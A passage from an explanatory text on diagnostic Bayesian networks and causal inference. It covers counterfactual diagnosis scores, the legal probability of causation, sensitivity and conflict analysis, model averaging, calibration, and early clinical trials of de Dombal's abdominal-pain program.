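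Courts face the same distinction. In *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2013) discuss a baby brought to hospital after a sudden life-threatening event, whose doctors suspect abuse. The probability that someone abused the baby is different from the probability that abuse caused the event. A child protection service needs to know about any abuse, even if it did not cause the event, whereas a court trying someone for causing the injury also needs to know whether the abuse caused it.

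Physicians need both answers too. An early cancer needs treatment even if it has nothing to do with the patient's cough, so her physician wants to know its posterior probability. To relieve the cough, the physician also has to know what is causing it, but Richens and colleagues go too far in treating diagnosis as fundamentally a search for causes.

### Curing one disease on paper

To find out whether a disease is producing a symptom, we can ask whether the symptom would have been there without it. The answer is a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened to this same person had one fact been different. Richens and colleagues build two scores from counterfactuals:

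- Expected disablement is the number of the patient's symptoms that we would expect to disappear if we cured the disease and changed nothing else.
- Expected sufficiency is the number of her symptoms that we would expect to remain if we removed every other possible cause, including causes outside the model.

For a patient with one symptom, each score is a probability. The scores differ when two diseases are each producing the symptom. Curing either one would leave the symptom in place, so neither disease gets any credit for disablement, but both get full credit for sufficiency. If a symptom appears only when two diseases are present together, the reverse is true, and expected sufficiency is the wrong score to use.

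Calculating these scores requires a structural causal model, in which each variable is a fixed function of its parents and some unobserved "noise". A Bayesian network's tables are not enough, because they do not connect the actual case, where the symptom is present, with the imagined case, where it may be absent. For a noisy-OR table, we can picture the noise as a set of switches. In the two-disease example, disease A's switch is on in 90% of people, B's in 60% and the leak's in 5%. The symptom appears if the leak's switch is on, or if the patient has a disease whose switch is on. These switches reproduce the original table exactly.

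Computing the counterfactual then takes three steps. We use the patient's findings to update the probabilities of the diseases and switches, set the disease to absent while leaving the switches alone, and work out whether the symptom still appears. The updating step takes too long in large networks, so Richens and colleagues use a twin network, a method Balke and Pearl introduced in 1994. The program makes a copy of the network for the imagined case and connects both versions to the same switches, so they describe the same patient. It enters her real findings in the original, sets the disease to absent in the copy, and uses ordinary inference to find the probability of the symptom there. Nodes that the cure cannot affect, such as the other diseases, need to appear only once.

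### When the ranking reverses

We now add a disease C to the example. It is present in 30% of people, independently of A and B, but produces the symptom in only 2% of people with C. Out of ten million people, 1,203,468 have the symptom. Of these, 398,209 have C and 91,124 have A, so the posterior probabilities are 33.1% for C and 7.6% for A.

Curing C would have removed the symptom only in people who have C, whose switch for C is on, and in whom nothing else is producing the symptom. A produces the symptom in 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9% of people and so fails to do so in 99.1%. The corresponding figure is 94% for B and 95% for the leak. The share of people in whom C alone is responsible is therefore

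0.3 × 0.02 × 0.991 × 0.94 × 0.95 = 0.00531

or 53,098 people in ten million. The same calculation for A gives 79,888. Dividing by the number of people with the symptom gives the expected disablement:

| Disease | Prior | Posterior | Expected disablement | Expected sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 7.5% |
| B | 10% | 52.0% | 46.7% | 49.9% |
| C | 30% | 33.1% | 4.4% | 5.0% |

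C is more than four times as probable as A, but A is more likely to be the cause. C's posterior is high only because C is common, and the symptom has hardly raised it. The disablement column adds up to 57.7%, which is the share of patients in whom one disease alone causes the symptom. The leak alone causes it in another 38.5%. In the remaining 3.8%, at least two causes are each producing it, so curing one disease would not remove the symptom.

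These scores rely on the arrows being causal. Richens and colleagues also describe how hospitals treated pneumonia patients with asthma more aggressively than other pneumonia patients, so fewer of them died. A program that learned from the records could infer that asthma protects people with pneumonia. To correct this mistake, the builder would have to include the treatment in the graph, because a different score would not fix it.

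### The test on written cases

Richens and colleagues compared the rankings on 1,671 written cases. For each case, one doctor described a typical patient with a particular disease, and other doctors checked that the description was realistic. All the rankings used the same three-layer network of risk factors, diseases and symptoms, so any difference in accuracy came from the ranking.

Another 44 doctors each diagnosed at least 50 of these cases. They could list as many possible diseases as they liked, and listed 2.58 on average. For each case the program gave a list of the same length as the doctor's, and a list counted as correct if it included the true disease:

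| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 71.40% |
| Ranking by posterior probability | 72.52% |
| Ranking by expected disablement | 77.22% |
| Ranking by expected sufficiency | 77.26% |

Ranking by expected sufficiency did better than 32 of the doctors and tied with one, while ranking by posterior probability did better than 21 and tied with two. Most of the improvement was in the diseases ranked below first place. When the list was limited to one disease, accuracy rose by 2.5%, but with lists of more than five diseases the program made about 30% fewer errors. In the worked example, too, B comes first in both rankings and only A and C change places.

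The new ranking placed the true disease higher in 24.7% of all cases and lower in 1.9%. It helped most when the true disease was uncommon, moving it up in 29.2% of cases for rare diseases and 32.9% for very rare ones, compared with about 15% for very common ones. The gains in accuracy were smaller, because these percentages include every case in which the true disease moved up. For very rare diseases, the average position of the true disease improved from 5.45 to 4.38.

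This is good evidence that the counterfactual scores are better at finding the cause in a written case, but written cases suit them unusually well. The doctor who writes a case starts with a disease and then describes its symptoms, so the correct answer is always a cause. The program gets no credit for listing a disease that the imagined patient would probably also have but that isn't causing her symptoms. Real patients may have several diseases and incomplete records, and nobody may ever find out what caused their symptoms. On the other hand, the doctors had an advantage over the program because they could read extra notes that it did not receive.

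All three researchers worked for Babylon Health, which had its own diagnosis and triage system. The article originally declared no competing interests, which they corrected in an *Author Correction* (2021). They also published the code and a reduced version of the data, and added a missing column for extremely rare diseases, but the accuracy figures did not change. Their preprint, *Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019), notes that the network they tested was not the one in Babylon's product. A later article on Alzheimer's disease, *Systematic review*, repeats the case for counterfactual diagnosis but adds no new trial. The most useful next step would be for an independent team to compare the rankings on real patients whose symptoms doctors had followed through treatment.

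### What the tables leave open

A had a higher expected disablement than C partly because of the noisy-OR rule. Other mechanisms can produce the same probability tables but lead to different answers, as a simpler example from Dawid and colleagues shows.

Ann had a headache, took aspirin, and recovered within 30 minutes. In a large randomised trial, 30% of patients recovered in that time with aspirin and 12% without it. If Ann is like these patients, how probable is it that the aspirin cured her? Here are two ways in which 100 patients could produce the trial's results:

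| Number of patients who would recover | If aspirin never prevents recovery | If nobody would recover either way |
|---|---|---|
| Only with aspirin | 18 | 30 |
| With or without aspirin | 12 | 0 |
| Only without aspirin | 0 | 12 |
| In neither case | 70 | 58 |

In both columns, 30 patients recover with aspirin and 12 recover without it. Ann took aspirin and recovered, so she belongs in one of the top two rows. In the left-hand column, the aspirin cured 18 of the 30 patients like her, or 60%. In the right-hand column, it cured all 30. Any other arrangement must give an answer between 60% and 100%, because the number who would recover either way must be between 0 and 12.

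Dawid and colleagues call this quantity the probability of causation, the probability that the outcome would not have happened without the exposure, given that both happened. If p1 is the rate of the outcome with the exposure and p0 the rate without it, the bounds are

max(0, 1 − p0/p1) ≤ probability of causation ≤ min(1, (1 − p0)/p1)

For Ann, the lower bound is 1 − 0.12/0.30 = 60%. The upper bound is 100%, because 0.88/0.30 is more than one. The interval is narrower when the outcome is common. With recovery rates of 90% and 60%, for example, it runs from 33% to 44%.

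A larger trial would measure the two rates more precisely but would not narrow the interval between 60% and 100%. Nobody can observe the same headache both with and without aspirin, so no trial can show how many patients would have recovered either way. A Bayesian could assume that this number is equally likely to be anything from zero to 12, which gives an 80% probability that the aspirin cured Ann. But the 80% comes from that assumption, and it would not change even if a trial of a million patients found the same recovery rates.

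Medical knowledge can help when the data don't settle the answer. If aspirin never prevents a recovery, the left-hand column applies and the answer is exactly 60%. The noisy-OR rule similarly assumes that a disease never removes a symptom, which is why the example with diseases A, B and C gave single figures.

Without the noisy-OR rule, the example's tables would allow an expected disablement between 6.6% and 7.1% for A, and between 4.4% and 24.9% for C. C's range is so wide because the same frequencies can arise in different ways. Among people with neither A nor B, the symptom occurs in 5% of those without C and 6.9% of those with it. Under the noisy-OR rule, the extra 1.9 points are attributed to C. But the figures would be the same if C prevented the symptom in everyone who would otherwise have had it and caused it in a different 6.9% of people. Few diseases are likely to work like this,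 so A's higher score is reasonable, but it depends on what doctors know about the diseases as well as on the frequencies. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that data alone cannot generally settle a counterfactual.

### More likely than not

In an injury claim, the claimant usually has to show that the defendant's act more likely than not caused the harm. Lawyers often ask whether the injury would have happened "but for" the act. In *A Note on Causes of Effects*, Pearl expresses this as the probability that the injury would not have happened without the act, given that both happened. Pearl calls this the probability of necessity, which is essentially the same as the probability of causation.

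The lower bound explains a rule of thumb used by some American courts, that a risk ratio above two satisfies the claimant's burden of proof. The risk ratio is the rate of an illness among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. If it is above two, the lower bound is above 50%. The lawyer's website *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation* quotes a federal court applying this rule in *Cook v. United States* (1982), a case about swine flu vaccine and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder.

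The rule does not work in reverse. With a risk ratio of 1.5 for a rare illness, the probability of causation is anywhere from 33% to 100%, so, as Dawid and colleagues point out, a court would be wrong to conclude that it is below 50%. The court does not know whether the claimant has reached the 50% threshold, and the law has to decide who loses in that case.

Even a risk ratio above two supports the claimant only under strict conditions. The exposed and unexposed people in the study must be comparable, as they are in a good randomised trial, and the claimant must be comparable to both groups. The court must also know enough about her that learning she chose to take the drug would not change its view of how she would have fared. This last condition would fail for Ann if she took aspirin only for her worst headaches and the court did not know how bad this headache was.

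Dawid and colleagues illustrate the difficulty using the example of benfluorex, a diabetes drug that the French authorities withdrew after studies linked it to heart valve disease. One study of more than a million diabetic patients found a risk ratio of 3.1 for hospital admission with valve disease, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.4 to 4.0. Under the conditions above, this would put the lower bound at 68%, or between 58% and 75% if we allow for the confidence interval. But the study was observational, and its adjustments for other differences between the patients were fairly crude. Another study started with 27 patients who already had valve disease and 54 who did not. That design cannot measure a risk ratio, only an odds ratio, which is close to the risk ratio when the illness is rare.

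When it is uncertain whether the exposure happened, as in the case of the baby, Dawid and colleagues multiply the probability of causation by the probability that the exposure happened. The disablement score for disease A is also such a product. A patient with the symptom has a 7.57% probability of having A, and if she has it, there is an 87.7% probability that she would not have the symptom without A. Multiplying the two gives 6.64%.

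### Can more data narrow the bounds?

Dawid, Faigman and Fienberg (*Fitting Science Into Legal Contexts*, 2014) distinguish questions about the "effects of causes", such as whether aspirin will help Ann, from questions about the "causes of effects", such as whether aspirin helped her. They argue that the second kind needs its own framework and possibly different data. Pearl (*Causes of Effects and Effects of Causes*, 2015) replied that combining trial data with observations of ordinary practice can sometimes give bounds narrow enough to meet the legal standard.

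Suppose that in a randomised trial, 5% of patients die with a drug and 4% die without it. The risk ratio is 1.25, so the lower bound is only 20%. In ordinary practice, half of the same population chooses to take the drug. Of those who take it, 3% die, compared with 7% of those who don't, so the drug seems protective.

But the trial shows that 4% of the whole population would die without the drug. The half who don't take it account for 3.5 of those four percentage points, so the half who do take it must account for the other 0.5. Only 1% of the people who take the drug would therefore have died without it. Since 3% of them died, the risk ratio among them is three. The two sets of data together, but neither alone, show that the probability that the drug caused the death of any one person who took it and died is at least 67%.

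Tian and Pearl, in *Probabilities of Causation: Bounds and Identification*, make the same point with an invented lawsuit over a man who died after choosing to take a drug. The manufacturer relies on a trial in which the drug barely raised the death rate, but the trial assigned the drug to participants rather than letting them choose. Combining the trial data with observational data on people who made their own choice gives a much higher probability that the drug killed him than the trial alone would suggest. Li (2022), in *Probabilities of Causation: Role of Observational Data*, works out when observational data are likely to improve the bounds on such probabilities enough to be worth using.

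The two sides disagree mainly about how to deal with the claimant's choice to take the drug. Dawid and colleagues require the court to know enough about her that her choice adds no further information. Pearl's method uses the choice as information, by working out how people who choose the drug differ from everyone else. It therefore needs both a drug trial and an observational study of people like her, and few claimants will have both. *On the Causes of Effects* (Dawid, Faigman and Fienberg, 2015), a reply to Pearl, also discusses the practical problems for trial courts.

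*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) shows that information about the patients can also narrow the bounds. Suppose that half of the patients in the aspirin trial had migraine. Of these, 50% recovered with aspirin and 10% without it, while the figures for the others were 10% and 14%. The overall rates are still 30% and 12%. If Ann has migraine, her lower bound rises from 60% to 80%. Even if nobody knows whether she has migraine, it rises to 67%. Of every 100 patients who took aspirin, 50 had migraine, and aspirin must have cured at least 20 of those 50. Only 30 of the 100 recovered, so aspirin cured at least 20 of the 30.

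Courts can also misread the statistics by comparing science's 5% significance threshold with the civil standard of proof. The 5% is the probability of seeing an association at least as strong as the one in the data if there were really none, whereas the court needs the probability that the exposure caused this person's injury. Barnes, in *Too Many Probabilities*, describes the temptation to treat both thresholds as accepted chances of error, 5% for scientists and 49% for civil courts, and to conclude that science is stricter than the law. This confusion resembles the prosecutor's fallacy. A highly significant result can still come with a risk ratio of 1.1.

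Finally, someone has to choose what to assume would have happened without the act. When American authorities sued tobacco companies over the cost of treating smokers, the companies could have argued that smoking saves health services money because smokers die younger. Dawid and colleagues report that courts usually refused to hear this defence. As a matter of policy, the courts compared the real costs with those of a world in which people smoked less and were healthier, but lived no longer than they actually did. The same medical data would lead to a different answer if the court assumed that the healthier people also lived longer.

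## Checking whether the answer holds for this person

A physician who reads "57.9%" can't tell from the figure alone whether it depends on a doubtful table entry, a mistyped test result or a missing arrow. She can learn a lot by changing parts of the network to see how much the answer changes, and by comparing the network's earlier answers with what happened to similar patients.

### Changing one number

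The first check is sensitivity analysis, which means changing the numbers of a model to see how far its answer moves. In the two-disease example, the test for A is positive in 5% of people without A. If we write x for this false-positive rate, the probability of A for a patient with the symptom and a positive test is

P(A | symptom, positive test) = 0.0072856 / (0.0072856 + 0.10593x)

With x at 5%, the probability of A is 57.9%. If the true rate is 1%, the probability is 87.3%, and if the true rate is 10%, it is 40.8%.

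In any Bayesian network, the posterior probability depends on a single table entry x in the same way, as a ratio of two linear functions:

posterior probability = (ax + b) / (cx + d)

The probability of the hypothesis given the evidence is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the evidence. The numerator and denominator are both sums over combinations of states, and the probability of each combination is the product of one entry from each node's table. A table entry x can therefore appear only once in any product, so neither sum contains x squared. When x changes, the other entries in its row must also change to keep the total at 100%, and the usual convention is to keep them in proportion to one another.

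The constants a to d come from the rest of the network and the evidence. A user can find the curve by running the network with three different values of x. Kjærulff and van der Gaag (2000), in *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient*, showed how to get the curves for every entry at once, by passing messages inward through a junction tree once and outward twice. For the patient with the symptom and a positive test, some of the results are:

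| Table entry | Value in the example | Lower and higher values | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 5% | 1% and 10% | 87.3% and 40.8% |
| Prior probability of A | 1% | 0.5% and 2% | 40.6% and 73.5% |
| Symptom with neither disease | 5% | 2% and 10% | 64.8% and 49.2% |
| Sensitivity of the test | 80% | 70% and 90% | 54.6% and 60.7% |
| Symptom with both diseases | 96.2% | 0% and 100% | 55.2% and 58.0% |

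The last entry has little effect on the answer, whatever its value, because so few people have both diseases. A builder with limited time to collect better data should focus on the false-positive rate or the prior. In their lecture notes, van der Gaag and Renooij recommend varying each entry only over the range in which its true value plausibly lies, since an entry that is known precisely introduces little error even if the answer depends on it heavily.

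Whether a change matters also depends on how the physician uses the answer. In the earlier example, she treats patients whose probability of A is above 25%, and the false-positive rate would have to exceed 20.6% to bring this patient's probability below that. But a rate of 6.9% would make A less likely than not.

*Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks* (van der Gaag and Renooij, 2001) defines the admissible deviation of a probability in a network as how far it can move without changing the most probable answer. The paper applies the idea to a network for staging oesophageal cancer, which has 932 probabilities. With no evidence entered, 206 of these could affect the answer, but with real patients' findings entered, up to 826 could. For one of the 156 patients, lowering a single probability from 5% to just under 4.8% changed the most probable stage and might have changed the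 treatment.

The change moved the probability of the original stage by only about 0.3 percentage points. The two leading stages were almost tied, so nearly any change could have reversed their order. A physician would have needed to see both probabilities, not just the name of the leading stage, to know that the choice was close.

The analysis has to use this patient's findings, because different evidence makes different entries important. Renooij and van der Gaag (2004), in *Evidence-invariant Sensitivity Bounds*, give the example of a network with 25 observable variables, each with three values. These have more than 800 billion possible combinations, so a builder can't check every future patient in advance, while the user needs to check only the current one.

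### Changing several numbers together

Varying the entries separately can make an answer look safer than it is. Suppose that the false-positive rate is really 10%, the prior probability of A is 0.5%, and 10% of people with neither disease have the symptom. Each change alone leaves the probability of A above 40%. Together they lower it to 19.4%, and the physician would no longer treat. If all three errors are in the other direction, and the true values are 1%, 2% and 2%, the probability is 94.9%. The combined effect is large because each error multiplies the odds of A again.

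Chan and Darwiche (2004), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, found that looking at one entry at a time can also hide which table matters. In their example, there is smoke and people are leaving a building, and the network gives a 2.87% probability that someone has tampered with the fire alarm. They asked what would bring this down to 1%. Changing several entries in the alarm's table together could do it, but changing any one of them could not, so someone who checked only single entries might conclude that the table is irrelevant.

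They also looked for the smallest changes that would bring the figure down to 2.5%. Lowering one entry from 85% to 67.7%, which divides its odds by 2.7, was enough. When they changed every entry in the table instead, each entry's odds had to change by a factor of only about 1.6. Small errors throughout a table can therefore change the result as much as one large error.

To vary two entries together, the user can draw a contour map whose lines join the pairs of values that give the same posterior probability. With more than two, the computation grows and people find the results hard to interpret, as van der Gaag, Kuijper and colleagues note in *Towards Uncertainty Analysis of Bayesian Networks*. The alternative is to change every entry at random, many times, and look at the spread of the answers.

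### The dispute over rough numbers

A large experiment of this kind seemed to show that rough probabilities are good enough. In *Why Is Diagnosis Using Belief Networks Insensitive to Imprecision in Probabilities?* (1996), Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues took three networks for liver and bile diseases, the largest with 245 nodes. They converted the probabilities to odds and multiplied or divided each by a random factor. At the lowest of their three noise levels, the factor was typically about ten, which turns 80% into 97.6% or 28.6%. They added noise separately to the priors, the leaks and the probabilities that a disease produces a finding, and tested 273 networks in all on simulated patients.

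Each network's score was the average probability it gave to the true state of each disease, present or absent. Noise lowered the score, but surprisingly little given how large the noise was. Errors in the probabilities linking diseases to findings lowered it the most.

Henrion and colleagues offered two explanations. The first is that a patient with many findings usually has a posterior probability close to 0% or 100%, where errors in the odds have little effect. Dividing the odds by ten turns 99.9% into 99.0%, but turns the 57.9% in the two-disease example into 12.1%.

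The second is that errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. For example, if 70% of a group of patients have a disease, one program might give every patient a probability of 70%, while another gives a random half 100% and the rest 40%. On average, both programs give the correct answer a probability of 58%. But under the second program, a patient's treatment could depend on which half she happened to be in.

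Veerle Coupé and Linda van der Gaag objected in 2002 that such an average hides what happens to the individual patient. Kjærulff and van der Gaag had already argued that the effect of inaccurate entries shows up in how much the probabilities vary, so the experiment settled nothing. The oesophageal network, with its hundreds of influential entries, supported their argument. The average is a reasonable place to start for a hospital deciding whether a network is worth having, but Coupé and van der Gaag's objection is right for a physician with one patient.

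In *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters*, Oniśko and Druzdzel (2024) repeated the experiment on Hepar II, a network with 70 variables for 11 liver diseases, using the records of 699 real patients. The average probability of the true diagnosis again held up, and even rose with the noise. But for individual patients, the noise changed the order of the most probable diseases.

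They then counted how often the diagnosis was correct, in Hepar II and in seven smaller networks built from other medical data. Accuracy fell in all eight as the noise increased, but small errors hardly mattered. On their scale, "small" means that the odds are typically wrong by a factor of less than about 1.6, which would move a true 50% to somewhere between 39% and 61%. In Hepar II, errors in the tables for laboratory tests reduced accuracy the most. In an earlier study, from 2013, they rounded the entries more and more coarsely and found a minimal effect on accuracy.

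Oniśko and Druzdzel also compared overconfident and underconfident experts. Table entries that were too extreme did less harm than random errors, and entries that were too cautious did the most. This helps when questioning an expert, but the comparison covers only whether the network ranks the right disease first. Overconfident tables can leave the diseases in the same order and still make their probabilities too extreme, which matters to anyone who acts when a probability passes a threshold. Accuracy is also an average over patients, so even a network that tolerates noise well needs a sensitivity analysis for a patient whose probability is close to the threshold.

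### Findings that do not fit together

Sensitivity analysis takes the evidence as given. But a network will calculate a posterior probability from almost any set of findings, including a set with a typing error in it. Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues (1990), in *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict*, proposed a simple warning sign. Findings with a common explanation should occur together more often than they would by chance, so their joint probability should be greater than the product of their separate probabilities. The conflict measure compares the two:

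conflict = log₂ [ P(x1) × P(x2) × ... × P(xn) / P(x1, x2, ..., xn) ]

A negative value means that the findings support one another, and a positive value means that they conflict. In the two-disease example, 11.5% of people have the symptom and 5.75% test positive:

| Findings | Product of separate probabilities | Joint probability | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom, positive test | 0.0066 | 0.0126 | −0.93 |
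| No symptom, positive test | 0.0509 | 0.0449 | +0.18 |

The second pair of findings is only about 12% rarer than it would be if the two findings were independent. A patient with this pair has a 1.6% probability of A and has most likely had an ordinary false positive.

Larger values deserve attention. Jensen and colleagues tried the measure on part of MUNIN, the network for nerve disorders, and asked its builder for a set of findings from a healthy person. The conflict was 23.3, which means that the findings were about ten million times less likely to occur together than if they had been independent. The program can split the total into parts, one for each place in the junction tree where findings meet, and the team used these to trace the conflict to a single measurement. The builder had written 200 microvolts instead of 540. Correcting it lowered the conflict to −1.5.

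A high conflict value does not always mean a mistake. *Conflict and Surprise* points out that any particular combination of many findings is improbable, so the user has to judge it against the other combinations that might have occurred. The patient may also have a rare disease. Jensen and colleagues give the example of a man whose neighbour phones to say his burglar alarm has gone off, while a seismometer in the house shows no vibration. Either a burglar or an earthquake would normally shake the seismometer, and the conflict value is 4.5.

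Suppose the network also includes floods, with a prior probability of one in 1,000. The two findings raise the probability of a flood almost fiftyfold, and the base-2 logarithm of that increase is 5.6. A cause can explain a conflict away if this number is larger than the conflict, as it is here. The man can look for evidence of a flood. When he sees heavy rain outside his window, the probability of a flood rises to 84%.

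If nothing in the network can explain the conflict, the true cause may be missing from it. For example, a program that monitors pregnancies from blood tests includes only diseases relevant to pregnant women, so it can't make sense of a man's blood sample. The conflict measure doesn't distinguish a missing cause from a faulty result, so it is best to check the entries first. *Cautious Propagation in Bayesian Networks* (Jensen, 1995) gives a fast way to withdraw some of the findings and recalculate the conflict among the rest. If withdrawing one finding removes the conflict, that test should be repeated.

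A reassuring conflict value is weaker evidence than a worrying one, because counting the same finding twice also makes the evidence look consistent. For example, two positive results from the same blood sample have a conflict of −1.42 if the network treats their errors as independent.

### Intervals around the answer

The tables are estimates, and some are based on far more cases than others. Suppose the 5% false-positive rate came from testing 100 people without A, five of whom tested positive. A 95% interval for the true rate runs from 2.2% to 11.2%, and putting these two values into the formula gives an interval of 38% to 76% for the probability of A. If the 5% came from 50 positives among 1,000 people, that interval narrows to 51% to 64%. When many tables are uncertain, the computer can repeatedly draw each one at random from the range consistent with its data, using the Dirichlet distributions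 described earlier, and calculate the posterior each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

The interval shows how precisely we can estimate, from the data, the share of people with the patient's findings who have A. Its calculation assumes the graph is correct, so if an arrow is missing, the true share could be well outside the interval.

A physician who must decide immediately doesn't need the interval. If 5% is her average estimate of the false-positive rate, 57.9% is the right probability to act on, whether the estimate came from 100 people or 1,000. The probability is a ratio of two linear functions of that rate, so averaging the numerator and the denominator over all the possible rates gives the same result as using the average rate. Henrion and colleagues similarly argue that imprecision matters only if it changes the expected probability.

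The interval becomes useful if she can wait. *An Implementation of a Method for Computing the Uncertainty in Inferred Probabilities* recommends reporting it because it helps the user decide whether to collect more information. Both intervals lie entirely above a treatment threshold of 25%, so better data on the test would probably not change the decision. If the treatment were dangerous enough to require a probability above 50%, the interval of 38% to 76% would fall on both sides of that threshold, and it might be worth finding out more about the test first.

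### When two graphs disagree

Henrion and colleagues concluded that getting the diseases, findings and arrows right matters more than measuring the probabilities precisely. Many network builders agree, although Oniśko and Druzdzel remark in *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Errors in Their Structure* that this belief has had little systematic study. The obvious way to check the structure is to draw the most plausible alternative graph and see whether the answer changes.

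In the repeated-test example calculated earlier, the probability of A is 95.7% under the first graph, where the two tests err independently, and 57.9% under the second, where the repeat always gives the same result as the first test. Bayes' theorem can weigh the graphs, like other hypotheses, by how probable each makes the evidence. The symptom and two positive results have a probability of 0.0061 under the first graph and 0.0126 under the second. If the physician considered the graphs equally plausible before seeing this evidence, the second now has a probability of 67%, and the average for A, weighted by the probability of each graph, is 70.2%.

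That average is a fair summary of her uncertainty, but asking the laboratory for a few dozen old records would settle which graph is right. Under the first graph, only 5% of false positives should be positive again on a second test, while under the second all of them should.

*Modelling competing legal arguments using Bayesian model comparison and averaging* (Neil, Fenton and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea to trials, where the prosecution and the defence may disagree about which variables matter and what causes what. In its invented murder case, the prosecution's network covers a threat, an eyewitness and the DNA findings. The defence's network covers a claim that the defendant and the victim were friends, and an alibi from the defendant's partner, who says they were at the cinema. The probability of guilt is 99.9% in the prosecution's network and 0.14% in the defence's.

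The judge or juror starts with weights of 80% for the prosecution's network and 20% for the defence's. Neil and colleagues then calculate the probability of all the facts under each side's account, which is 0.33 for the prosecution and 0.05 for the defence. This raises the prosecution's weight to 96%, and the average probability of guilt is also about 96%.

Cross-examination then brings out new facts. The defendant often visited the scene, which would explain why his DNA was there. A camera at the cinema recorded someone matching his description, and the eyewitness had failed to pick him out of a line-up. The probability of the facts falls to 0.00001 under the prosecution's account and rises to 0.091 under the defence's, and the average probability of guilt drops to 0.03%. A single network combining both arguments puts the probability of guilt at 0.28%, which would lead to the same verdict.

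The method shows that a network can give a high probability of guilt and still explain the facts badly. Even after cross-examination, the prosecution's network gives a 96% probability of guilt, and its poor fit to the facts is clear only when the two sides' networks are compared. But the method's results depend on choices that are hard to justify. With equal starting weights, the first average would have been 87% instead of 96%. The defence's network scored low at the start mainly because it left out some of the facts, and Neil and colleagues gave each of those a probability of 50%. A defendant has no duty to explain everything, and Neil and colleagues accept that the court may need to treat some silences more leniently. The example also scores each side's network on the assumption that its own conclusion is true, whereas ordinary model averaging would use the probability of the facts without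 assuming a verdict.

The more serious difficulty is that both accounts may be wrong. The weights always add up to 100%, so a poor network can get most of the weight simply because the other is worse. Neil and colleagues suggest adding a third, default model in which the case is not proven either way. In their example, tossing a coin for each of the six original facts would get them all right with probability 0.016. If a network gives those facts no higher a probability, that is a useful warning sign that it does not explain them.

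### Whether the figures hold for people like her

The last check compares the network's answers with what happened to real people, whereas the earlier checks examine only the network itself. A network is well calibrated if, among the people to whom it gives a 70% probability of having the disease, about 70% turn out to have it.

Good calibration overall does not guarantee good calibration for this patient. Suppose that the 5% false-positive rate is an average of 2% in people under 60 and 8% in people over 60, that the two age groups are the same size, and that everything else in the example is the same for both. Out of ten million people, those with the symptom and a positive test are:

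| Age | With A | Without A | Share with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 36,428 | 10,593 | 77.5% |
| Over 60 | 36,428 | 42,372 | 46.2% |
| Everyone | 72,856 | 52,965 | 57.9% |

The network gives all these patients a probability of 57.9%. That figure is too low for every younger patient and too high for every older one, yet the network would appear perfectly calibrated in a study of the whole group. The builder would fix this by adding an arrow from age to the test result.

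A single accuracy figure can hide similar differences. In the lecture notes by van der Gaag and Renooij, the oesophageal network gave the recorded stage for 133 of the 156 patients, or 85%. It was right for all 58 patients it placed in the two most advanced stages, IVA and IVB, but for only 73 of the 95 it placed in stages IIA and III, or 77%. A stage III result therefore deserves less confidence than the 85% suggests.

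Accuracy also ignores how much probability the network gave the correct stage. One patient with stage III cancer counted as a success because stage III had a probability of 36.2%, just ahead of 35.0% for the next stage. Another counted as a failure, with 37.1% for the correct stage and 37.5% for a different one. The Brier score treats such cases more evenly. For each patient, it adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth, counting the true stage as one and the others as zero. A perfect forecast scores 0, and one that gives a wrong stage a probability of 100% scores 2. The network's average was 0.29, compared with 0.76 for giving every patient the overall frequencies of the stages. The score can be calculated for any group of patients, but it mixes calibration with the ability to tell patients apart, so it can't replace a direct comparison of predicted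 probabilities with observed frequencies.

Checking a subgroup requires many patients. To check the 46.2% figure to within about ten percentage points, a clinic would need roughly 100 older patients with the symptom and a positive test whose true diagnoses it later learned. In the example, that means following about 6,300 people over 60. Finding enough patients in a narrower reference class would take even longer. The check is hardly possible for a whole criminal case, because there aren't 100 similar cases in which the truth is known. A court can ask only for the records behind separate parts of the network, such as how often the laboratory reports a false match.

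Each of these checks can detect some failures and not others:

| Assumption | Sign that it has failed | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The table entries are accurate enough | A plausible change moves the answer across the decision threshold | Sensitivity analysis, first with one entry and then with several |
| The findings are correct | The conflict disappears when one finding is withdrawn | Conflict measure, followed by repeating the test |
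| The graph includes the true cause | A high conflict that no cause in the network explains | Conflict measure, followed by a search for other causes |
| Findings without an arrow between them are conditionally independent | The answer drops when the builder adds the arrow | A rival graph, and records of how often the findings err together |
| The tables rest on enough cases | A wide interval that includes the decision threshold | Random draws of the tables |
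| At least one side's account is adequate | Every network makes the facts improbable | Comparison of the networks with one another and with guessing |
| The population resembles this person | Probabilities differ from frequencies among similar people | Calibration within the subgroup |

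## How diagnostic networks have performed on patients

A network can pass all these checks and still be of little use in a hospital, because the doctors may already be right as often as it is or may have no time to consult it. Finding out requires testing it on patients. Some of the best evidence is old and comes from de Dombal's program for acute abdominal pain, which used simple Bayes.

### Abdominal pain in Leeds

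In 1971 de Dombal's team followed 304 patients who came to a surgical unit in Leeds with sudden abdominal pain. A registrar, a doctor training as a specialist, examined each patient, and the team entered the findings into the computer. The surgeons did not see the result, so it could not influence their diagnosis. The disease to which the computer gave the highest probability matched the final diagnosis in 91.8% of patients, compared with 79.6% for the diagnosis made by the most senior doctor to see each patient.

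Much of the difference came from appendicitis. The computer correctly diagnosed 84 of the 85 cases, and the senior doctors diagnosed 75. The doctors also diagnosed appendicitis in 27 patients whose pain turned out to have no apparent cause, while the computer made this mistake with six.

The team took its probabilities from patients' records. *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* reports that the program did significantly worse when they used clinicians' estimates instead.

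The trial ran until August 1972 and covered 552 patients. The doctors improved during that time too. The share of inflamed appendices that burst before the operation fell from 36% to 4%, then rose back towards its old level after the trial ended. Taking part probably helped the doctors, perhaps by getting them to record every finding carefully.

### The same program in eight hospitals

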